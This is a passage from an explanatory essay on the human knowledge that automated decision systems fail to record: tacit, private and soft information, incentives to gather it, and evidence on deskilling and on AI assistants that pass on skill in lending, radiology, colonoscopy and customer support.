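# Human judgement that cannot be audited, and what is lost when AI systems decide

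## What do people know that an automated system's records miss?

Banks, hospitals, courts and employers use automated systems to recommend decisions, and sometimes to make them. These systems work from recorded data, but the people around them often have other knowledge, such as a fact nobody entered, a skill they cannot describe, or an impression of someone they have met. The term "unrecorded judgement" covers whatever a person brings to a decision that is not in the system's data. It can improve or worsen the decision, and an outsider often cannot tell which, because the person's reasons are not recorded.

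The standard example comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas in 1954. Suppose a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer should ignore the formula, though it need not be faulty. It may predict very well on ordinary evenings, and broken legs are so rare that a statistician could collect data on hundreds of evenings without encountering one. The observer knows a fact that settles this case and that the formula does not take into account.

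Meehl concluded that the research of his day strongly favoured formulas over clinicians, and *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of his work, treats that conclusion as having held up. The broken leg is an exception that even someone who favours formulas has to allow.

It is also an unusually easy exception, because the observer can state it in a few words, a sceptic can confirm it by knocking on the man's door, and nobody needs training to see why it matters. Most objections people have to a system's recommendation lack at least one of these features.

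### Private information, tacit knowledge and soft information

Private information means facts, such as the broken leg, that a person has and the system does not, whether or not the person could state them. Tacit knowledge is skill or perception that a person can use but cannot fully put into words, such as the ability to pick out a friend's face. Soft information consists of impressions that a person can state but nobody else can verify.

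The classic case of soft information is from banking. Stein (2000), in *Information Production and Capital Allocation*, describes a loan officer who has worked with the president of a small company and has come to think him honest, prudent and hardworking. The officer can easily say so, but he cannot document any of it in a report that would convince his superiors. With a mortgage application, by contrast, the bank can decide mainly from items such as the income on the applicant's recent tax returns, which anyone in the hierarchy can inspect.

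Stein's model gives one reason why the superiors should not just take the officer's word. Every manager in the model wants as much capital as possible for his own division, so a manager who knows more about his projects than the chief executive does will call them all good whether or not they are. She therefore learns nothing from his report. Someone with soft information can thus fail to convey it even when he is articulate and telling the truth.

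The table compares the three kinds. A log here means the record a system keeps, as a decision happens, of the data that went in, the recommendation that came out, and what the people involved then did.

| Kind | Example | Can the person state it? | Can a system log it? | Can someone else check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private information | The man broke his leg this afternoon | Usually, and here easily | Yes, if there is a place to enter it | Often: a doctor can confirm the fracture |
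| Tacit knowledge | Recognising a friend in a crowd | The conclusion, but hardly the grounds | The conclusion only | Sometimes the conclusion, rarely the way the person reached it |
| Soft information | A loan officer's belief that a borrower is honest | Yes | Yes, as the officer's opinion | Not directly |

The loan officer's opinion of an applicant is the clearest example of a judgement that can be logged but not checked. He can type "seems trustworthy" into a notes field, and the bank can keep the note for decades. Someone who opens the file later will learn that he held this opinion but will have no way to check what he based it on.

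"Private" describes who has the knowledge, "tacit" how far its owner can express it, and "soft" whether anyone else can confirm it, so a single judgement can involve all three. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, a keynote on software assurance, Shaw (2026) recalls a visit to a chemical plant that had just installed a central control room. The room received data from the whole site, yet the company had less control over the plant than it had expected. Experienced operators had been anticipating trouble from what they noticed on their rounds, such as an unfamiliar smell, a changed sound or a whiff of oil, but operators sitting in the control room no longer walked the rounds.

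An operator's warning of this kind is private, because the control room's data did not include what he noticed. It is likely to be partly tacit, because he may be unable to say exactly how a pump's sound has changed. It is also soft for a colleague who stayed in the control room and has only the operator's word for it. Shaw calls the faint trace that such knowledge leaves in stored data a "digital shadow". A solid object can cast a square shadow when lit from one side and a round one when lit from above, and a person who sees only the shadows may guess the wrong object.

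### What people cannot say, and what they merely have not said

The idea of tacit knowledge goes back to Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* quotes and examines his best-known sentence, "we can know more than we can tell". Polanyi's example was that we can recognise a familiar face among a million others but usually cannot explain how we do it.

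The slogan is ambiguous. It might mean that people cannot tell everything they know at once, though they could put each part into words if asked, or that some parts can never be put into words. The difference matters a great deal to anyone designing an automated system, because patient questioning would recover the missing knowledge in the first case but not in the second.

In the 1970s Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of gas laser that already worked in American laboratories. Written instructions existed, but Collins found that no scientist managed to build the laser from written sources alone. Everyone who succeeded had got some crucial part of the knowledge through personal contact. Even a scientist who already had a working laser found it surprisingly difficult to build a second.

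Decades later, Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, separated three things that Polanyi's phrase had covered.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that someone could put into words with some effort, but hasn't yet. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers, Collins says that it is tacit "for no deep reason". People may be keeping a secret, or an expert may not realise what a newcomer needs to hear, which Collins calls mismatched saliences. He now thinks that much of what the laser builders learned in person was of this sort.

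Such an omission can cause an accident, as in a case that Shaw retells from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. A computer controlled a chemical reactor, and the written requirement was that it should leave all controlled variables as they were after a fault. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened a valve to add catalyst. The engineers had used "controlled variables" to mean things like temperature and pressure, but the programmers took it to mean values in the software, including the valve setting. The reactor overheated. Either group could have cleared up the misunderstanding with one sentence, but nobody realized that the other group needed it.

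Somatic tacit knowledge has to do with the human body and brain. Balancing on a bicycle is the usual example. Polanyi worked out that a rider tipping over by an angle α should steer into a curve on that side with a radius proportional to v²/α, where v is the speed. At a given speed, the further the bicycle leans, the tighter the curve has to be. Riders cannot use this formula because they cannot measure and calculate fast enough while falling. A robot with quicker reactions perhaps could. Collins infers that this part of cycling can be explained in principle, even though cyclists cannot explain it.

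Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by living there. The rules of a language are one example. Riding a bicycle through traffic also takes this knowledge, as well as balance, because the rider must judge what other road users will accept. Collins ranks the three kinds of tacit knowledge as weak, medium and strong by how strongly they resist being made explicit. He holds that only the collective kind resists this "as far as we can foresee", but he says this is not a prophecy, because someone may yet find a scientific explanation of social life.

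An automated procedure in medicine can depend on collective tacit knowledge that it does not contain. In *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties*, a review of Collins's book, the physician Henry considers a decision algorithm for diagnosing rashes. Before anyone can use it, a patient must decide that the rash is bad enough to see a doctor, and that threshold differs between cultures. The doctor must then recognise it as a rash, rather than a bruise or a burn, to choose that algorithm. These judgements determine which cases the algorithm is used on, but they are not steps in it.

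Henry has some evidence about how much unspoken knowledge people could put into words if prompted. He and his colleagues filmed routine visits to the doctor, then interviewed the doctors and patients, using the film to prompt them. Most of the comments concerned things the participants had not noticed during the visit, which Henry classes as relational. Several patients recognised features of their own way of talking for the first time. The result is encouraging for anyone who hopes to recover such knowledge, but the method favours it, because interviews can't collect knowledge that people are unable to put into words even when prompted.

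Collins observes that all three kinds feel the same to the person who has them and mostly occur together, so that person can't tell them apart either. When an expert says "you can't write this down", that may be true, or the expert may never have tried to.

Collins counts a skill as less tacit once somebody has explained it or built a machine that performs it. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that this confuses the task with a person's knowledge of how to do it. Even if a machine can type as fast as any typist, a skilled typist still finds the keys without thinking about where they are, and knows no more than before about how she does it. The objection seems right, at least for checking decisions. Engineers who build a model that reproduces most of a doctor's diagnoses have made the task explicit to that extent, but they have not found out why the doctor disagreed with the model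 in a particular case.

The same essay questions whether the early laser builders knew that the inductance of a certain wire, the top lead, was important. They copied existing designs, including short leads that worked. If nobody was paying attention to the length of the lead, it is hard to say that anybody *knew* it had to be short. Part of what makes an experienced team successful may thus lie in its habits and equipment rather than in anyone's head, so interviewing the team would not reveal it.

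### What makes a judgement auditable

An override is a person's decision to depart from what a system recommends or has done. In an audit, someone other than the person who made a decision checks it later, using a record. A judgement is auditable if the auditor can reconstruct and check it from the record.

This definition involves a judgement, a record and a checker. A claim that a judgement is "non-auditable" is incomplete unless it specifies the record and the checker, just as calling a town "far" is incomplete without saying from where.

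Suppose the observer in the broken leg example works with the formula's predictions and can override them. If the log holds only the prediction and the override, an auditor sees an employee departing from a good formula for no visible reason. If the log also includes the observer's comment, the auditor can read that the man had broken his leg, and if it includes a note from the hospital, the auditor can confirm it. The observer knows the same thing and draws the same conclusion in all three cases, so the judgement becomes auditable only because the record changes.

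Soft information can move in the same direction, a process Stein calls hardening. As early as 2000, he noted that credit-scoring models and information brokers such as Dun and Bradstreet seemed to be hardening more and more of what lenders know about small firms. A score built from past payments lets a superior check whether a borrower has paid on time, which is evidence of reliability. But that is not quite what the loan officer had noticed about the man, and the score may leave out some of the officer's impression.

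Who does the checking can matter as much. A second operator who walks the same round a few minutes later can confirm the smell of oil, but could not do so a week later. An inspector at head office who has only the sensor readings cannot confirm it at all. Shaw similarly distinguishes implicit context, which someone could in principle infer from other information, from tacit context, which is undocumented and which people often have not consciously put into words. The reasons behind a piece of software may be implicit for a reader who has all the project's internal discussions, but impossible to recover for a reader who has only the code.

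An organisation partly chooses how much of its staff's judgement can be audited. It does so when it decides which fields a form contains, how long to keep notes, and whether to use auditors who have done the job themselves. Often the reasons for a decision cannot be checked because the form had no place to record them. Some judgement would remain unauditable even with a better form, since no comment box can capture how someone recognises a face.

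### Why it is a resource, and why the lack of a check matters

Unrecorded judgement is a resource because it can improve a decision, people spend effort to acquire it, and an organisation can use it or waste it. Stein's loan officer, for example, has to research local businesses before he has any impression worth acting on. An organisation cannot separate this judgement from the person who holds it as easily as it can separate data, so the bank does not have it when the loan officer is absent or stays silent.

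Writers have no common name for what people know and records miss. Economists call it private information or soft information, depending on whether they care more about who holds it or who can verify it. Some research on people working with algorithms uses "unique human knowledge", and Shaw, writing for software engineers, uses "tacit and implicit context". These labels are not interchangeable, because a claim about facts that a person could have typed in may not hold for a skill that the person cannot describe.

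Several of these names also assume that the person *knows* something, which nobody has yet shown in a given case. A hunch may be noise, and the same officer might have judged the same borrower differently on another afternoon. It may also be prejudice. An officer who turns an applicant down because something felt wrong may have picked up on evasive answers about unpaid bills, or he may have disliked the applicant's accent. He need not be lying in either case, and he may not know which it was, because people feel sure of their hunches whether they come from knowledge, noise or prejudice.

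A telephone call could confirm the broken leg, but nobody can confirm the loan officer's feeling, and the log records the same override whether he was perceptive, tired or biased. If the bank trusts every such override, it leaves prejudice unchecked, but if it forbids them all, it will sooner or later ignore a fact as decisive as the broken leg. The bank can't learn much by examining a single case more closely. Finding out whether a loan officer sees something real in borrowers, or an emergency-room doctor sees something in patients that a risk score leaves out, requires looking at many decisions and how they turned out.

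## How is this knowledge lost when a system takes over the decision?

A loan officer's impression of a borrower helps a bank only if it informs the lending decision. When a scoring system takes over that decision, the impression may be left out, either because the designers included no field for it or because they built the system from earlier officers' verdicts without the work behind them. The officer still has her knowledge, but nobody uses it. Worse, she may stop visiting borrowers once her opinion no longer counts, and so never gain that knowledge in the first place. After some years, she and the people she trains may be unable to form a useful opinion of a borrower.

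### Fixed inputs

Designers choose a scoring system's inputs before anyone applies. Each application then becomes a row with the same columns, such as income, debts and years in business. If an important fact about an applicant has no column, the clerk leaves it out. The fact then has no effect on the score, and the row contains no sign that it was left out.

Suppose a bakery's takings fell by a third last year because the council dug up the street outside. The street reopened last month, and the loan officer knows this because she walked down it. The system records takings but not roadworks, so it gives this bakery the same score as one whose customers have gone for good.

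The economist Hayek (1945) made the classic argument about facts of this kind in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, written against central planning. He granted that a panel of experts might be the best holder of scientific knowledge, meaning knowledge of general rules, but he thought that people underrated "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples include a shipper who makes his living by filling tramp steamers that would otherwise sail half empty, and a manager who knows of an idle machine. He argued that such knowledge cannot reach a planner as statistics, because compiling statistics means lumping together things that differ in location, quality and other particulars, and the decision may depend on those differences. He concluded that the planner must leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

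Hayek's argument applies only partly to a scoring system. His planner worked with totals, whereas a scoring system keeps a separate record for each applicant. It still loses information, because two bakeries with the same entries get the same score however much they differ in other ways. Adding more entries to each record would reduce the loss, but someone has to think of each one in advance. Hayek held that economic problems arise only from change, and it is hard to design a form that anticipates change.

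Hayek thought that the man on the spot needs to combine his local knowledge with information about what is happening elsewhere, which he gets from prices. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users everywhere economise without having to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. A system's recommendation can do something similar for a loan officer by condensing the histories of thousands of other borrowers into one number, which she can weigh alongside what she knows about the street. This works only while she has some part in the decision. Hayek wrote that people's special knowledge is of use only if the decisions that depend on it are left to them "or are made with [their] active coöperation".

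In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott described how officials make a society "legible", or easy to survey and manage from a distance, by imposing standard categories such as permanent surnames, uniform measures and land registers. One of his main cases is German scientific forestry, which began in the late eighteenth century. Foresters treated a forest as a quantity of timber, then planted new forests with a single species in straight rows so that the timber was easier to calculate. The first generation of trees grew very well, but the second did badly because the foresters had cleared away much of what had kept the soil fertile, which they had not recorded in their tables.

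Hayek complained that categories leave things out. Scott describes a further problem, in which foresters made the forest resemble their categories. A milder version of this may happen at a bank that lends only on documented income, as its customers come to be people who are good at documenting their income.

Scott uses the Greek word *metis* for the practical knowledge people gain from experience with a particular place or trade. He cites the work-to-rule strike as evidence of how much depends on it. Workers can nearly halt an operation by following every regulation exactly and doing nothing else, because the regulations don't cover everything the job requires.

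A system that reads free text can take in much more information than a form with twelve boxes. But somebody still has to type the facts in, and people leave out what seems too obvious to mention, as users also do when they instruct an AI agent.

### Labels that keep the verdict and drop the work

Machine learning seemed to offer a way round the problem of tacit knowledge. Builders of earlier "expert systems" had to get experts to state their rules, which experts often could not do. Machine learning developers instead collect examples, each of which pairs an input, such as an X-ray, with a label, such as a diagnosis. They call these labels "ground truth", and the software finds patterns that link the inputs to them.

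*Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) describes managers at a large American hospital discovering how little of a radiologist's work such labels contain. For 11 months in 2019, the researchers followed 23 managers in the radiology department, most of whom still read images themselves. They observed 31 meetings and held 22 interviews while the managers assessed five AI tools. One tool outlined brain tumours, one estimated a child's bone age from a hand X-ray, two looked for breast cancer (in mammograms and in ultrasound images), and one sorted chest X-rays so that doctors could see urgent cases first.

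The developers reported high accuracy for all five tools. They usually measured it by AUC, which for a cancer detector is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen image with cancer above a randomly chosen image without. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect tool gives 1. The mammogram tool had an AUC of 0.93, which was 0.11 higher than the radiologists' AUC. The managers then tried each tool on their own hospital's images, mostly taking the judgement of one or two senior colleagues as the right answer. None of the tools met their expectations. One manager said that the brain tumour tool included half the scalp in its outlines.

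To find an explanation, the managers compared what the tools worked from with what radiologists do. The ultrasound tool used two cropped images and none of the clinical facts that a doctor would consider. In the mammogram study, the radiologists had read each image without seeing the patient's earlier ones, because the developers wanted an even comparison with the software. Radiologists regard skipping earlier images as malpractice. Lebovitz and colleagues call this the difference between "know-what", the answers that experts record, and "know-how", the practices they use to reach an answer they can accept.

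The loss begins with the training data. A radiologist compares a new image with last year's, reads the patient's history, perhaps telephones a colleague, hesitates between two diagnoses and writes one down. The developer keeps only the new image and the written diagnosis, so the data omits last year's image and the radiologist's hesitation. Software trained on thousands of these pairs can learn which images tend to receive which diagnosis, but not how the earlier image would have changed the answer. A high test score may not reveal this gap, because the developer calculates it from more labels of the same kind.

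This criticism fits some of the five tools better than others. The labels for the bone tool were the average of three radiologists' estimates, and those for the chest tool came from four radiologists. But the labels for the mammogram tool were biopsy results, and those for the ultrasound tool were pathology results or a doctor's diagnosis a year later. A biopsy provides new evidence about the patient, so it can show that the radiologist was wrong as well as the software. Lebovitz and colleagues describe the mammogram readers as people who produced labels, which is hard to reconcile with labels taken from biopsies. If these readers were instead the radiologists the developers compared the tool with, they were working without evidence they normally use, which may explain some of the tool's 0.11 lead.

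The trials may also have disappointed for other reasons. Everyday images are messier than research images, and the managers were using a few local colleagues as the standard for tasks on which radiologists often disagree. The study gives good reason to think that labels omit how experts work, but it does not measure how much this reduces accuracy. The managers did go further with three of the tools, including the one for brain tumours, because one manager thought the existing way of measuring tumours was so bad that almost anything would improve on it.

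Labels can also mislead managers about who is doing the work. Lebovitz and colleagues recount a study by Pachidi and others of a sales department that acquired a predictive tool. The sales staff kept selling in their own way and used the tool only for show. This use produced new data, which helped train the tool and made it look more legitimate. The company eventually laid off the entire sales staff.

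### Information that nobody goes to get

The loan officer knew about the roadworks because she had gone to look. Whether she goes next time depends partly on what will happen to her findings.

Suppose she needs a benefit of more than 50 to justify the time and trouble of a site visit, and what she learns is worth 100 to her on average if her view prevails and nothing if it doesn't. If her view prevails with probability *p*, her expected benefit is 100*p*, so she visits only if *p* is above one half. She goes when *p* is 0.6, because the expected benefit is 60, but not when *p* is 0.4, because it is only 40.

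If a bank cuts *p* from 0.6 to 0.4, it loses all the value of her findings, not just a third, because she stops making the visits that produce them. Real visits vary in cost, so the decline would be more gradual. At 0.4 she would still visit the shop round the corner, at a cost of 20, but not the farm an hour away.

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole gave a general version of this reasoning in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority often belongs to whoever has the information, since a boss who knows nothing about the options will usually approve what an informed subordinate proposes. In their model, the boss finds out about the options with probability *E*, and then picks the one she likes best. The subordinate's research matters only when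 she has not found out, which happens with probability 1 − *E*. If his favourite project is worth *b* to him, each extra unit of probability that he finds it is worth (1 − *E*)*b*. He puts in effort until the burden of doing a little more would outweigh that gain, so he makes less effort to learn about the options when *E* is higher.

The loan officer's *p* corresponds to 1 − *E*. A scoring system always produces an answer, so if management always follows it, *E* is in effect 1 and the officer no longer has a reason to visit. This is true even if the score takes no account of the roadworks, whereas Aghion and Tirole's boss overrules her subordinate because she has learned what the options are worth to her.

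In an article on banks published in 2002, Stein adds that the effect depends on the kind of information. In a large bank, research that yields only soft information may well be wasted, so a loan officer does less of it than she would in a small bank, where she makes the loan herself and can use what she learns. But if she can document her findings, she may have more reason to gather them at a large bank, because a good file can win her capital that would have gone to another division. The staff of an automated bank will therefore probably keep collecting information, but of the kind the system uses. Economists have tested this prediction mainly on small-business lending.

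Athey, Bryan and Gans add an AI system to this kind of model in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020). An organisation decides whether the AI or an employee has the final say. The AI's choices are closer to what the organisation wants, but the employee will make an effort to learn about the options only if doing so might affect the decision. Where the organisation needs that effort, it may do better to give the employee authority, to spend less on making the AI reliable, or even to adopt an AI that is somewhat biased.

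The loan officer's numbers show how buying a better AI can leave a bank worse off. Suppose the bank upgrades its system and, because it trusts the new one more, lets *p* fall from 0.6 to 0.4. If the officer's findings are worth as much to the bank as to her, and the bank doesn't pay for her effort, it loses 60 per borrower. The bank is better off only if the upgrade improves its other decisions by more than that. A test of the new system's accuracy would not reveal the loss.

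These models assume that people weigh the effort against the chance of being heeded. Some people will make the effort regardless. A conscientious doctor may examine a patient thoroughly whatever the software recommends, and a loan officer may visit the site because a regulator requires it. The models also assume that the visit is worth making. If the officer learns only that she dislikes the baker's manner, the bank is right to discourage the visit.

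The records can also be misleading. Once the officer has stopped visiting, her remaining disagreements with the system rest on less information, so they will probably turn out worse. A manager who reviews them will then see a good reason to lower *p* again, and may not realise that *p* was already low before her disagreements got worse.

### Skill that fades or never forms

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. If doctors come to depend on these marks, they may get worse at finding growths themselves, and would then be less likely to notice one that the software missed.

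Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for such a decline at four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021. After that, the tool was on for some dates and off for others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years of experience on average.

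The study was observational, and Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, around the time the centres introduced AI. This left the centres free to take more people from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Different patients or a faster pace could have lowered the detection rate without any loss of skill. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found a decline, but they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

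Another result makes a simple loss of unaided skill a less convincing explanation. In the same later period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the 734 examinations they did with AI, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI before the tool arrived. The difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. But if the doctors had lost only their ability to manage without the marks, we would expect them to do at least as well with the marks as they once did without them. Perhaps the patients or the workload had changed, or perhaps the doctors had become less attentive whether the tool was on or off. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI if the doctors in the unaided group have already got used to it.

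"Skill" may also be the wrong word for what declined. Budzyń and colleagues suppose that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. That seems more likely than that they forgot, within three months, how to do something they had done for decades. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation", meaning that doctors practise less what the tool does reliably and pay more attention to other things, such as inspecting the whole surface of the bowel. They think this becomes dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong. In a reply, Budzyń and two co-authors stressed that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

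A Norwegian trial has since tested the hypothesis and found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after it was removed. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

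| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors did better while they had the tool, but neither group did significantly better or worse after losing it than before they had it. The trial was small, and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, who are the better comparison with the Polish ones, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times what they had been before the tool, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. A modest decline is possible, but one as large as the Polish estimate, an odds ratio of 0.69, looks unlikely, though the two studies used different measures and different tools.

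In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats the Polish result as an early signal that needs confirmation. Given the Norwegian trial, that seems about right, or even a little generous to the Polish result.

Neither study provides much evidence about people who never learn to work without AI. Pedersen's inexperienced doctors had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who learned with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than those who learned conventionally, although the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors. Marks on a screen may teach a beginner where to look. The same may not hold for a junior loan officer who sees a score but never hears why an older colleague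 distrusts it, because the score doesn't show where to look.

Economists have also modelled the loss of knowledge across a whole society. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026), Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar assume that a good decision needs both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of the particular case. When someone works on her own problem, she learns about her case and also adds a little to the general knowledge. She has no reason to take that addition into account, because it mostly benefits other people. If an AI gives her good advice about her case, she no longer needs to do the work, so she doesn't add to the general knowledge.

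General knowledge also makes individual effort more productive, so as it shrinks, people have even less reason to learn. If the AI's advice is accurate enough and people readily cut their effort in response, general knowledge in the model can eventually disappear, even though everyone still receives good personal advice. Greater AI accuracy makes people better off up to a point, after which further gains make them worse off. Better ways of pooling what people learn make the collapse less likely.

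This is a theoretical result, not a forecast. It depends on how sharply people reduce their effort and on the assumption that only human effort replenishes the shared stock of general knowledge. If AI systems also added reliable general knowledge, the stock might not run down. In the model, no individual user would notice the loss, because each gets better advice than before.

### Which losses can be reversed

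The missing field is the easiest problem to fix. The bank can add a box for temporary disruption this week, and the officers can probably fill it in from memory for recent applicants. Poor labels take longer to fix. A hospital can ask radiologists to judge the images again with the earlier ones beside them, or it can wait for biopsies and follow-up. One of the managers in the hospital study said it takes at least a year to learn whether an apparently clear breast scan missed a cancer.

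The bank can restore the loan officer's incentive to visit borrowers by giving her view more weight, and she may start again the following month. But nobody can recover what she would have seen in the months she stayed away. The log records the scores and loans from that time, but not the condition of the shops that nobody visited.

People who once had a skill can practise it. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods of work with the AI switched off, and separate checks of how well doctors do with and without it. An organisation that has let its experts go may be able to hire them back, but only while they are available. Shaw says Ford is attempting this with senior engineers after it tried to replace people with AI and lost critical knowledge.

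An archive of an expert's decisions is likely to be an incomplete record of a skill that nobody else has learned. Shaw describes several papers from a 2026 conference on software architecture, in which researchers used AI to work out the design of programs from their code. They could mostly recover the modules and their dependencies, but mostly not the ideas that had led the designers to arrange them that way. Written instructions were also incomplete for Collins's laser builders. If the last officer who could judge a borrower in person retires without a successor, the bank will have a complete list of the loans she approved, but new officers will have to learn the skill from borrowers, as she did.

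## Can more data or better models replace it?

When the last loan officer who could judge borrowers in person retires, the bank loses something valuable only if her judgement improved its loans. Research comparing experts with formulas gives some reason to doubt that it did.

### Formulas against experts

When Meehl reviewed the evidence in 1954, he found about 20 comparisons between statistical methods and informal judgement. The statistical method did at least as well in every one, even though many of the equations were far from the best possible.

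Lewis Goldberg's study from the 1960s is typical. He gave 29 psychologists the results of a personality questionnaire for 861 psychiatric patients and asked them to classify each patient as psychotic or neurotic. On average they were right 62% of the time, and the best reached 67%. A formula that added three of the questionnaire's scores and subtracted two others reached 70%.

Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989), in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment*, held that a fair comparison gives both sides the same data. This is a sensible test of which side combines information better, but it excludes whatever the expert knows that isn't in the file. A psychologist who had met Goldberg's patients might have noticed things that the questionnaire missed.

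Some studies gave the experts extra information, but Dawes and his co-authors report that this often did not narrow the gap. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies and found a similar result. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinicians did substantially better in only 6% to 16%. Clinicians did relatively worse when the data included an interview. Studies with interviews may have differed from the others in other ways, but the finding still weakens the case for the loan officer, who forms her impressions by meeting people.

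A rare but decisive fact like the broken leg barely changes an average. If such a fact turns up in one case in 200, a clinician who always spots it and otherwise follows the formula gains at most half a percentage point of accuracy, which a study of a few hundred patients would hardly detect. Wrongly overruling the formula in another one case in 200 would cancel that gain. The record is therefore consistent with people knowing important things that formulas miss, as long as they also overrule the formula too often when they have no such knowledge.

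Some formulas also depended on human impressions. In one early comparison, an equation clearly outperformed the psychiatric staff, but the "facts" it used were rather vague inferences of the kind the staff made every day. The equation combined these impressions in place of the staff, but someone still had to observe the patients to form them.

### Learning a skill that nobody can state

A formula like Goldberg's needs someone to turn the case into numbers first, and for a long time nobody could do that for many skills. In 2014 the economist David Autor named this difficulty "Polanyi's paradox". A conventional program needs explicit instructions for every step, so programmers cannot automate a skill that nobody can spell out. Autor used this to explain why computers had replaced many people in middle-paid routine jobs, such as bookkeeping and repetitive assembly, but far fewer managers or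 cleaners. A manager has to persuade people and a cleaner has to find her way around an untidy room, and neither can write down how she does it.

The expert systems of the 1980s ran into the same difficulty. They helped diagnose diseases and recommend loans but had little commercial success (Brynjolfsson and Li, *The Economics of Generative AI*, 2024).

Machine learning weakens the paradox because software can try to learn an expert's skill from a record of what she does, whether or not she can explain it. Labels that record only a verdict provide little information about that skill, as the radiology managers found, but a full transcript of someone at work provides much more.

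Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied an AI assistant that a large business-software company gave its customer-support staff. The assistant used OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to suggest replies during text chats, and staff could accept, edit or ignore the suggestions. The developers trained it on transcripts of past chats and their outcomes, giving extra weight to chats by the best performers. They wanted it to learn, for example, when to ask a clarifying question or how to calm an angry customer.

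The data cover 5,172 support workers, 1,636 of whom received the tool. The tool raised the number of problems they resolved per hour by 15% on average, and by about 30% for less skilled and less experienced workers. The fifth of workers whose earlier performance was weakest gained 36%. Workers with the tool did as well after two months in the job as workers without it did after more than six. The strongest fifth did not become significantly more productive, and their resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly.

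Because the company assigned the tool at random only in a small pilot, the researchers compared workers who received it at different times. They got similar results with several statistical methods, so the average gain looks fairly reliable, at least for this company.

It is harder to show that the tool spread the best workers' skill. The pattern of gains fits that explanation, because the best workers would learn little from their own methods. But an assistant that merely wrote fluent English and found the right help page would also help beginners most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared what workers wrote, using a measure of similarity in meaning that runs from 0 to 1. Among workers with the tool, the similarity between strong and weak workers rose from 0.55 to 0.61, and the weaker workers' writing changed more. For comparison, the same worker's chats from one month to the next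 scored about 0.67 before the tool arrived. The researchers call this evidence "only suggestive", since the topics of the chats may also have changed.

The assistant occasionally stopped working, and during these failures people who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. Those who had followed its suggestions closely showed this improvement, but those who had mostly ignored them did not. Failures were rare, so the estimates are imprecise, and a short chat is not necessarily a good one. Still, some workers seem to have learned something they could use without the assistant, which is the opposite of what the Polish colonoscopy study suggested.

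This is strong evidence that software can pick up tacit skill and pass it on, but text chat is an unusually favourable setting. Almost everything the worker learns about the customer's problem comes through the chat, which the company keeps. A loan officer also learns from the street outside the shop, and a transcript of her conversations would not include that.

Even in text chat, the assistant made no suggestions on topics where it had too little training data. It cut the time spent on moderately rare problems by about 14%, compared with about 10% on the most common ones, which workers already knew how to handle, and about 11% on the rarest.

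The best workers also increasingly followed the assistant's advice, although doing so slightly lowered the quality of their work. Later versions of the assistant learn from these workers' chats. If the workers stop devising their own answers, the developers will have fewer good examples of how to handle new problems. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of such a decline, but their study covered only the first months of use.

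*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a more recent field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, found less benefit. It reports that an AI tool improved the service interaction but not how well problems were resolved, and that the tool disrupted the workflow of the best performers. Resolution may not have improved because software learns how good workers talk to customers more easily than how they find out what is wrong. Another possible reason is that many customers' problems depend on things no reply can change, such as a late parcel.

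### Many fixed facts or a few chosen ones

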